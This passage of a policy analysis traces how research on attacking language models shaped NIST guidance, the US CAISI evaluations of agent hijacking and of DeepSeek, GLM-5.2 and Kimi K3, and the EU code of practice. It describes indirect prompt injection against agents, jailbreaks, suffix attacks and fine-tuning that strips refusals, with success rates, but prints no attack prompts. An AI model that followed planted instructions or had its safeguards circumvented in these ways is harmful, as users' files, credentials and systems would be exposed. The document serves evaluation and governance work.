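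It also cautions, as AI 800-1 does not, that jailbreak tests may not systematically show whether a system is valid and reliable. A list of successful prompts shows that failures exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

The Profile also handles benign fine-tuning better than the document devoted to misuse. It suggests verifying that fine-tuning has not compromised a model's safety and security controls. This applies whatever the reason for the fine-tuning, so it covers companies with no hostile intent as well as attackers. The Profile offers no method, and Qi and colleagues showed with their secret phrase that a model can pass such a check and still be compromised. But it is right for companies with no hostile intent to run the check after every change.

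### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a reference work for people who build and defend AI systems. The current version of its language-model chapter appeared in the March 2025 edition. The chapter sorts attacks by the attacker's aims and capabilities. The aims include making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private data and, new in this edition, enabling misuse by getting around the owner's restrictions. The capabilities include sending queries, controlling some of the training data, planting material the model will read, and changing the model itself.

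This scheme preserves information that the other two texts leave out. NIST places the suffix attack among methods that use optimisation to find a harmful input, and explains that attackers can run the search on an open-weight model and then try the result on a closed one. It treats the removal of refusals by fine-tuning as a separate attack, fine-tuning circumvention, which requires the ability to change a model's weights directly or through a provider's service. A reader who starts from the taxonomy is unlikely to use a study of downloaded weights as evidence about a chatbot.

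NIST takes its explanation of hand-written jailbreaks from *Jailbroken* (2023) by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. Some jailbreaks make two of the model's objectives conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm. Others move the request into an area that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. The explanation therefore also applies to the attack in *Sandwich Attack*.

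In its taxonomy, NIST also describes theoretical limits on what any defence can achieve, and recounts how stronger attacks later broke many published defences against earlier kinds of adversarial input. For indirect prompt injection, it advises designers to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit what the model can do when one succeeds. Results from later in 2025 support this advice, as Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested.

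AI 100-2 keeps more of the research's qualifications than the other two texts do, particularly on the access an attack requires. It classifies attacks but does not report how often they succeeded or who judged the answers, so readers still need the papers for those details. It also gives companies no procedure for deciding whether to release a model, which AI 800-1 was meant to provide.

### The standing of the three texts in late 2026

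AI 800-1 appears never to have become final. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. The project continued at first because the guidance also rested on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. When NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, the call for comments was still open until 15 March. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025 but mentions only the two drafts. The office that wrote them has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

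A developer may still follow the second draft, and it remains good evidence of what US officials considered sensible practice in January 2025. But it has less authority than an ordinary NIST guideline, because NIST asked for corrections and never published a corrected text. Another round of revision might have caught the errors in the entries on resistant training and unlearning.

AI 600-1 is final and voluntary. AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned reference page, lists it as unchanged in early 2026. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from AI 600-1's parent document, the AI Risk Management Framework. Those subjects overlap with several of the twelve risks in AI 600-1 but not with its advice on attacks.

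AI 100-2 is also final and voluntary. NIST published the 2025 edition two months after the revocation, so it never depended on the order.

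## Government attack tests and the guidance built on them

NIST based its guidance on misuse mainly on experiments by universities and companies, but for agent hijacking it also had its own experiments. In January 2025, staff at its U.S. AI Safety Institute published measurements of how often hijacks succeed. Two months later, NIST advised designers to assume that some will. An agency that both runs the attacks and writes the guidance is less likely to misread a study, because the drafters can ask their colleagues what a number means. But it may also want the tests to support its government's trade policy.

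The office has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's page on the January 2025 study now credits CAISI, while the catalogue entry for the study's code, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still credits the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Anyone tracing citations to the study has to search for both names.

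### The hijacking study of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The staff used AgentDojo, a test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent encounters an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. The hijack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

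In earlier AgentDojo tests, this version of Claude had been among the models most resistant to hijacking. The staff began with the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, the strongest of which worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, to check that the attacks worked on more than the practice tasks. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although they had not been designed for them.

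| Success rate | Attack and tasks | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo, workspace tasks | 1 |
| 81% | Strongest attack written for this model, workspace tasks held back for testing | 1 |
| 57% | Average over five selected attacker tasks | 1 |
| 80% | The same five attacker tasks | 25 |

The 11% and 81% are hijacking success rates against the same agent, before and after the attackers improved their methods. CAISI gives the lower figure as "11% for the strongest baseline attack", but some secondary accounts wrongly describe it as the success rate against "baseline defences". The study did not compare defences, and this error would lead readers to conclude that the right defence keeps hijacking down to 11%. The lower rate shows only that old attacks had mostly stopped working on the agent. A company that tested its agent with published attacks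 and reported 11% would be reporting accurately, but its agent would still be highly vulnerable to newer attacks.

The 80% in the last row, unlike the 81%, is a success rate after repeated attempts. The staff repeated each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the rate would have risen to practically 100%. It did not, so the attempts were far from independent. Attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and kept failing in others. Applying the usual formula for repeated attempts to an average success rate can therefore overstate how much repetition helps an attacker.

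CAISI also warns against relying on the average success rate because some tasks do much more harm than others. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Suppose the email attack works 90% of the time and does 1 unit of damage, while the ransom attack works 20% of the time and does 100. The expected damage is then 0.9 units from the email and 20 from the ransom. In CAISI's results, downloading and running a malicious program was one of the most worrying tasks and also had a high success rate.

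The tests used a simulation, one model and attackers who had time to study it. The study is strong evidence that fixed lists of attacks underestimate hijacking, but it does not show how often criminals hijack agents in practice. Nasr and colleagues reported a similar result for published defences later that year. The UK institute's public library of tests includes the extended test environment, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* credits the extension to the joint exercise, so other evaluators can use the American additions without citing the American study.

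### A competition with 250,000 attempts

A public competition can try more attacks than a small government team. One run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, drew more than 400 participants, who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies helped design the analysis, and CAISI summarised the results in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

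The participants hijacked every model at least once. This is the finding most likely to end up in a policy document, but it is compatible with very different levels of security. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model was the target of about 19,000, so even one that resisted 9,999 attempts in every 10,000 would have been hijacked about twice. CAISI adds that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a buyer can't assume that the newest or most capable model is the safest one to give access to an inbox.

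The results on transfer are more useful for writing test requirements. Some attack families worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. An evaluator who tests a robust model with attacks developed on a weaker one will therefore tend to overestimate its robustness. The 2023 suffix attack only partly fits this pattern, since it transferred from weakly guarded open models to several closed ones.

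CAISI will also receive data from the competition, including the participants' attack strategies, to improve its own tests. This gives the government a large collection of recent attacks, written by people competing to succeed, that most outside researchers lack.

### DeepSeek and the American comparison models

The tests became more political when CAISI turned to Chinese models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate them, and on 30 September it published results for DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared these with American models, namely OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability.

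NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

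The jailbreak result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result because NIST gives both jailbreak rates. For hijacking, "12 times" could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%. A 60% rate would make the DeepSeek agent unusable for anything sensitive, while a 6% rate might be tolerable for an agent with few permissions. In its announcement, NIST also refers to "frontier" models for hijacking and "reference" models for jailbreaks without listing which of the four models each term covers. This matters because gpt-oss is the only open-weight model among them.

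Press coverage added confusion. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives jailbreak rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. NIST's figure of 94% for DeepSeek is just below that range, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations. TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through their makers' services. That cannot be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The provider of a closed model may apply its own filters, which could account for part of the gap that the article attributes to the models themselves.

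Officials then stretched the findings further. Lutnick said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, and its results are not evidence about others, such as the French developer Mistral. One reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) was that "PRC models are easier to subvert", which extends a finding about DeepSeek to every developer in China. The evaluation supports only the narrower claim that three DeepSeek models resisted these attacks much less well than a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

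### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political attack presented as science. Hartford has a stake in the argument as a maker of models that don't refuse requests, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

Hartford criticizes CAISI's choice of models to compare with DeepSeek. He argues that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones, and that tests of Llama, Mistral or Falcon would have shown DeepSeek to be ordinary. He overlooks gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI did include, though he calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" elsewhere in the essay. Still, one such model gives little basis for separating the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, points out that the American models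 did not include Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The "U.S. models" all came from two companies.

Hartford also objects that some of the benchmarks were private, so nobody outside can repeat the tests. Secrecy is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions, but it means outsiders must trust the tester. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) gives at least one reason for caution. It compared CAISI's ability scores for DeepSeek with the accepted ones and found that three matched closely, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming, was far off. The discrepancy does not directly affect the jailbreak results, but it shows how much the tester's set-up can change a score. CAISI now notes that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

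Hartford argues less convincingly that there is no security problem because a downloaded model sends no data anywhere. He is right that the evaluation found no spyware, but hijacking is a separate danger. A hijacked agent on the user's own computer can still send files to a stranger, whatever country its weights came from.

The charge of political motive is harder to settle. CAISI's official duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, which is an odd task for a neutral tester. But the office has since published results that do not favor American companies. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) found the model about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 announcement had stressed that DeepSeek cost more. The experiments therefore look more reliable than the press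 statements about them.

The DeepSeek V4 evaluation measured ability and cost and had no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), written in June, cites the evaluation in a footnote. A reader who remembers the 2025 headlines might mistake the citation for new evidence about DeepSeek's security.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI examined attacks again in July 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Z.ai, the developer whose staff co-wrote the framework on open-weight risks with Concordia AI, had published the model's weights in June. It had reported no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards.

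The hijacking test had two parts. In the first, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, with four different attacker tasks. It chose the best attack for each combination of route and task on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI had shown in January 2025 that a model's resistance to known attacks proves little, so in the second part an automated system generated attacks tailored to each model and tried them one after another. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The second result is more informative, but it covers only one attacker task and one route.

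CAISI's summary compares GLM-5.2 with "other evaluated PRC open-weight models", while its section on agents uses the broader "other open weight models". The narrower phrase is safer to quote. Either way, the result contradicts the idea that all Chinese models are equally easy to subvert.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times. The jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in its answers, much as Souly and colleagues had found with other models. But when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, it never refused. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, so no jailbreak was needed. A jailbreak success rate would not reveal this problem,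 because it measures only how well a model's existing refusals withstand attack. On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI states that in these tests the American models had their providers' filters switched on, as they do for the public. The Chinese models ran on CAISI's own servers without added filters, as they would for someone who downloads them. The comparison is fair for an organisation choosing between a hosted model and one it downloads and runs without filters, but it is a poor way to judge which models have better refusal training. It also does not cover Chinese models that a hosting company has placed behind filters.

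The report also has the clearest statement on removable safeguards in any of these evaluations. CAISI writes that safeguards on open-weight models, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted", so tests that use prompts alone give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. This is accurate and better qualified than NTIA's version two years earlier. CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so the statement must rest on other people's research, yet none of the report's four footnotes refers to an attack study. By 2026 the finding that Lermen, Gade and their colleagues had demonstrated on Llama 2 was so familiar to the government's testers that they stated it without a source.

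Two weeks later, on 23 July, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released the model as a hosted service on 16 July but had not yet published its weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. Governments can thus test an open-weight model before its release becomes irreversible, at least when the developer offers a hosted version first. However, neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

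Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes also measured the practical effect of this failure, which the attack studies of 2023 had not done. They used a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models, tested with their filters off, averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker. The result therefore supports a conclusion only about small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and the institutes limit their conclusion to such networks.

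### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

In December 2025, the UK institute reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its best-known finding on jailbreaks is that the time its experts needed to find a universal one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

A summary should report both that every system can be jailbroken and that safeguards have become many times stronger. Reporting only the first suggests that safeguards achieve nothing, while reporting only the second suggests that the problem is nearly solved. Hours of expert work are a better measure than a bare success rate, since they give some idea of the effort an attack takes. They still depend on who the experts are and what they know about the system. A team that has spent years attacking models will be quicker than a newcomer, and a patient criminal group can spend weeks on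 an attack.

The hours also measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, other users need only a few minutes each to use it. The public then depends on the provider to fix the flaw quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model to fix it. An increase in hours for the best-defended closed models is therefore no evidence that open-weight models have become safer.

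### The request for information and the Agent Standards Initiative

The clearest case of an official text drawing on these tests is a request for information on the security of AI agents, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January. An agency uses such a request to gather evidence from companies, researchers and the public for later guidance, and the request creates no duties. NIST justifies this one partly with its own experiments, writing that research by CAISI's technical staff "has demonstrated risks of agent hijacking".

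The sentence accurately states only that risks exist, and it gives no rate that a reader could mistake for the frequency of real attacks. But it omits the finding that would have helped respondents most, namely that an agent can withstand known attacks and still fail against new ones. A company that responds with its results on a public benchmark may therefore be giving NIST another figure like the 11%, which covers only known attacks.

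This is among the strongest evidence of influence in the field, because the agency names its own attack research in the text as part of the background to its questions. It is weaker evidence that research persuades governments, since the researchers and the drafters work in the same office.

NIST lists several protections that organisations have begun to use. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them, so a hijacker cannot make it forward the inbox. A zero-trust design checks each action rather than assuming that anything inside the system is safe. Under an instruction hierarchy, the model is trained to rank the developer's and user's instructions above text it finds in documents. The first two protections limit the damage after a hijack, while the third tries to prevent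 it. A tailored attack succeeded 81% of the time, which is a strong argument for starting with the first two.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in early 2026. Its three parts, according to NIST, are industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. Attack research is mainly relevant to the third. The initiative's stated purpose is for people to adopt agents with confidence, and it presents security more as a condition of adoption than as a reason to hold agents back. This is a shift in emphasis from AI 800-1, in which the same office advised developers to delay a model if its risk was too high.

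The initiative is a programme of work, not a standard. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to December 2026 includes AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The list has no finished guideline on agent hijacking, but NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a partner in the initiative, publishes separately.

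### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

Two other NIST projects could bring the findings into everyday security work. NIST IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 has three themes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Hijacking falls mostly under the first. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and planned to publish a fuller draft afterwards. The Profile is voluntary and organised around outcomes that a company should achieve, so findings about attacks help decide which outcomes to prioritise but do not set a required success rate.

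The control overlays are more concrete. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as rules on who may access a system and what it must log. An overlay selects the controls that fit a particular kind of system and adapts them. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together. An overlay for an email agent could turn the advice on least privilege into an instruction to separate permission to read email from permission to send it.

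The hijacking study came early enough to have informed both projects, but both also draw on decades of ordinary security practice, and least privilege is much older than language models. The overlays may still come to have the most force of any text discussed here, because federal agencies already have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue. Attack tests could also gain force through procurement, since CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support the evaluation of AI models at the purchasing stage. A company could then lose a contract because of a poor result on a hijacking test, even though no statute mentions hijacking.

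## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them adversarially, whereas NIST can only advise developers to attack their own safeguards. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not do this testing. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, names both fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks but cites none of the studies that demonstrated them.

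### Adversarial testing in the Act

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. The largest Llama 2, at about 8.4 × 10²³, falls far short. The largest Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

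6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The Act covers some open-weight models. It exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) quotes the four duties in Article 55. A provider must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. Evaluation includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article doesn't require the model to achieve any particular result, so a provider whose model fails every test has still met the duty to test, although it must then assess and mitigate the risk under the second duty.

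The Act's recitals explain the regulation without creating duties. Recital 114 calls for testing, especially before release, and allows either the provider or independent outsiders to do it. Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the conditions that affect systemic risk.

The attack papers came out early enough that they could have influenced the Act. The European Parliament proposed rules for what it called foundation models in June 2023, six weeks before the suffix attack became public. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and by then all the main attack papers of that year were out. The Parliament's announcement the next day listed adversarial testing among the duties. Officials then finished the recitals, and the member states' ambassadors approved the full text on 2 February 2024.

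Timing is the only evidence that attack research led to the inclusion of "adversarial testing", and the idea was older. Leading American companies had promised the White House that they would conduct internal and external red-teaming a week before the suffix attack appeared. The phrase about guardrails is closer to what the fine-tuning studies had shown. But Executive Order 14110 had already named the removal of safeguards as a risk of published weights, so the EU's negotiators could have taken the point from the order.

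### What signatories promise about attacks

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, appointed independent experts to write the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten safety and security commitments for companies that sign it. Five passages concern attacks on safeguards.

Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it when identifying risks.

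Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are testing. For example, a developer might worry that a criminal gang with two good programmers and €50,000 will use its model to attack hospitals. If the gang could fine-tune the model, the evaluators must fine-tune it too. Otherwise they might mistake the model's refusal to break into a hospital network for an inability to do so.

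Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to test how well the safeguards work "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The more the case for release depends on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. Evaluators must also consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguards and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" under the same kinds of pressure, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, refusal training, and releasing a model in stages.

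Under Measure 4.1, signatories must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the possibility that attackers will circumvent, deactivate or subvert safeguards, and that evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities. This is clearer than NIST's second draft because the margin is part of a decision the developer makes. Neither NIST nor the code's drafters specify how large the margin should be.

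Signatories report all this to the AI Office before they release a model. The report must compare the risks the model poses when safeguards are in place with those it poses when its abilities are fully elicited. It must also explain how evaluators scored the answers and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are few, but they let an official check the scoring against actual answers, and the AI Office can ask for more.

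The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. A signatory can skip outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and finds none, or if its model is no riskier than a comparable model that already counts as safe. Measure 3.5 gives outside researchers some protection from retaliation.

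The code's main gap is that it sets no budget, period or level of skill for the attacker behind "adversarial pressure". For theft of model weights, by contrast, the drafters describe a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. For adversarial pressure, each signatory takes these details from its own risk scenarios, so two companies could test similar models against very different attackers and both report that their safeguards are sufficiently robust.

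### From "potential to remove guardrails" to "adversarial pressure"

The code went through three public drafts before the final version. The first, from November 2024, already dealt with removable safeguards, but in more general terms.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | "Potential to remove guardrails" | "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" |
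| Standard for safeguards | Proportional to the risk | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against attack |
| Tests of safeguards | Assess and report their effectiveness | Also assess it under fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking |
| Elicitation | Best in class, to bring out the model's full abilities | State of the art, and at least equal to likely misusers |
| Weaknesses | Describe limitations, and state where adequate mitigations do not yet exist | Describe the limitations of the safeguards in use |
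| Risk too high | Release possible with better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis | Release only once the risk is acceptable |

The first draft's wording on guardrails comes from the Act. The draft lists four items in a row: the potential to remove guardrails, access to tools, novel and combined modalities, and release and distribution strategies. Recital 110 lists the same four in a slightly different order. This is strong evidence that the drafters borrowed from the recital, so the phrase doesn't show that they were drawing on an attack paper themselves.

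The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept the phrase and made it somewhat firmer by committing signatories to consider such factors in their risk analysis, where the first draft had called them "particularly relevant". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) had signatories also consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their mitigations in that analysis. By July, the code required safeguards to be robust.

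The final text is stronger on attacks overall, but adding "adversarial" to the item on guardrails narrowed it. The older phrase also covered safeguards accidentally weakened by benign fine-tuning. Appendix 3.3 may still cover this, because it requires evaluators to consider whether the safeguards' effectiveness will change, but companies have to infer that themselves.

The final text also drops the first draft's requirement that developers state where adequate mitigations do not yet exist. Under that requirement, a developer of a powerful open-weight model might have had to write that it knew of no way to keep the model's refusals in place. Under the final text, it describes the limits of the safeguards it uses, so it can give a less awkward answer.

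The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, the concrete evidence signatories would have used to show that they had kept a commitment. An indicator could have defined "robust" in measurable terms, such as the number of hours a safeguard must withstand attacks by an expert team.

It is hard to say who asked for any of these changes because the drafts don't attribute edits to commenters. The drafters received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first and 336 on the second. After the third draft, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and to member states, and the chairs planned others for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Providers therefore had a direct route to the drafters, but this doesn't show that they influenced Measure 5.1. Some changes loosened the requirements and others tightened them, and a company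 lobbying for lighter duties is unlikely to have asked for tests under fine-tuning attacks.

### How attack research could have reached the drafters

The only outside report that the final chapter names is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND. The chapter's description of the ten professionals follows one of the report's categories of attacker almost word for word, with dollars changed to euros. The drafters were therefore willing to take a threat model from research when a usable one existed. The jailbreak literature had no scale for attacks on safeguards as convenient as RAND's scale of attackers for theft.

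Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the code's working group on technical mitigations. One example in Measure 5.1 is techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase that also appears in the abstract of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper Bengio co-wrote. The paper proposes mathematical proofs of safety and is not about attacks, but the match shows that wording from a drafter's own field could enter the code.

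Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, had co-written *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the policy paper that NTIA cited for an account of the suffix attack. At least one drafter therefore very likely knew of that attack well before work on the code began. Anka Reuel, another vice-chair of the group, was the lead author of *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, which warned that policymakers often assume technical tools that do not exist. That warning also applies to "sufficiently robust" safeguards for open-weight models.

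The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is the most substantial link between attack research and the code. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Bengio's working group, was one of the report's lead writers. The interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The December 2024 draft of the code lists the interim edition among the international documents that the drafters used to decide which risks were sufficiently recognised. The citation supports the choice of risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not the wording on safeguards.

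The report's editions are more pessimistic than the code. The interim edition warned that no existing technique could give quantitative guarantees of a model's safety. The January 2025 edition added a discussion of open weights, noting that nobody can roll back all the copies of a published model or make sure they receive safety updates. That edition appeared between the code's second and third drafts, in time to inform the final wording. The 2026 edition recommends several layers of defence.

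The code mentions fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks but not how often they succeed. The drafters list refusal training alongside filters and staged release without saying that refusal training is the easiest of these to undo once someone has the weights. They also don't expressly ask signatories to combine these safeguards. A code is a set of commitments and doesn't have to review the evidence, and the vaguer wording has stayed accurate longer than a success rate from 2023 would have. However, this wording leaves a signatory free to rely on the weakest safeguard until the AI Office objects.

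The case for influence therefore rests on the people involved and the shared subject matter. Attack research almost certainly shaped what the drafters believed about safeguards, and "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" refers to the two types of attack that the 2023 papers made prominent. But by 2025 both terms were common in the field, so they can't be traced to any single study.

### "Sufficiently robust" when anyone can download the weights

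Measure 5.1 is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If "sufficiently robust" means that a safeguard must survive fine-tuning, refusal training in an open-weight model never meets the requirement.

Developers of open models object that such a rule would amount to an unstated ban on open releases. The AI Alliance had made a similar complaint about NIST's guidance. The code's drafters expected the problem and asked in the first draft how providers could monitor published models without major side effects for users, and what an open-weight provider could do after a serious incident.

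The code's drafters wrote in the third draft that commitments "may need to be adapted" to the tools available to developers who freely release their weights. The final version of the safety and security chapter has no separate rules for these developers. But Measure 5.1 takes the release strategy into account, the chapter suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, and the duty to guard weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them.

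"Taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy" could still mean either that an open model needs less robustness, because its developer has fewer tools, or that it needs more, because its attackers have more tools. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study on Commitment 8, deals with who inside a company is responsible for risk, but its method of interpretation offers a way to choose between these readings. The study interprets the code by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect.

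All of these favour the stricter meaning of Measure 5.1. "Sufficiently" implies sufficient for some purpose, which Commitment 5 states is keeping systemic risk acceptable. The lenient meaning would also weaken the requirement where fine-tuning attacks are easiest, leaving the words "fine-tuning attacks" with little effect.

The stricter meaning does not amount to a ban. Let *H* be the risk from a model whose safeguards are gone, *h* the risk while they work, and *q* the share of would-be misusers who get past them. With a margin *m* and a tolerance *T*, the developer may release the model if

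*qH* + (1 − *q*)*h* + *m* ≤ *T*

The formula is an illustration and does not come from the code. Suppose *H* = 20, *h* = 2, *m* = 2 and *T* = 10. If a fifth of misusers get past a closed model's safeguards, the total is 4 + 1.6 + 2 = 7.6, which is below *T*, so the developer may go ahead. If the developer publishes the weights, *q* is close to 1 and the total rises to about 22, which is above *T*. If the unguarded model's risk, *H*, is only 7, the total is about 9, and the developer may publish the weights even though the model's refusals offer no protection.

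For an open-weight model, the decision depends almost entirely on what the model can do without safeguards, so refusal training hardly counts in its favour. The relevant evidence is a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of its own open-weight model in 2025. If a model fails such a test, its developer can withhold the weights, at least at first, which is one of the drafters' examples. The developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, although O'Brien and colleagues tested this only on models far smaller than the largest Llama 3.1.

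This approach has its own difficulty, because *H* changes over time. People will find better ways to fine-tune a published model, or train it on specialist data that its developer never considered. Signatories must update their reports when such developments undermine their reasoning, but updating a report does not change the copies of the model already in circulation. Neither the drafters nor NIST says that open-weight models therefore need a larger margin.

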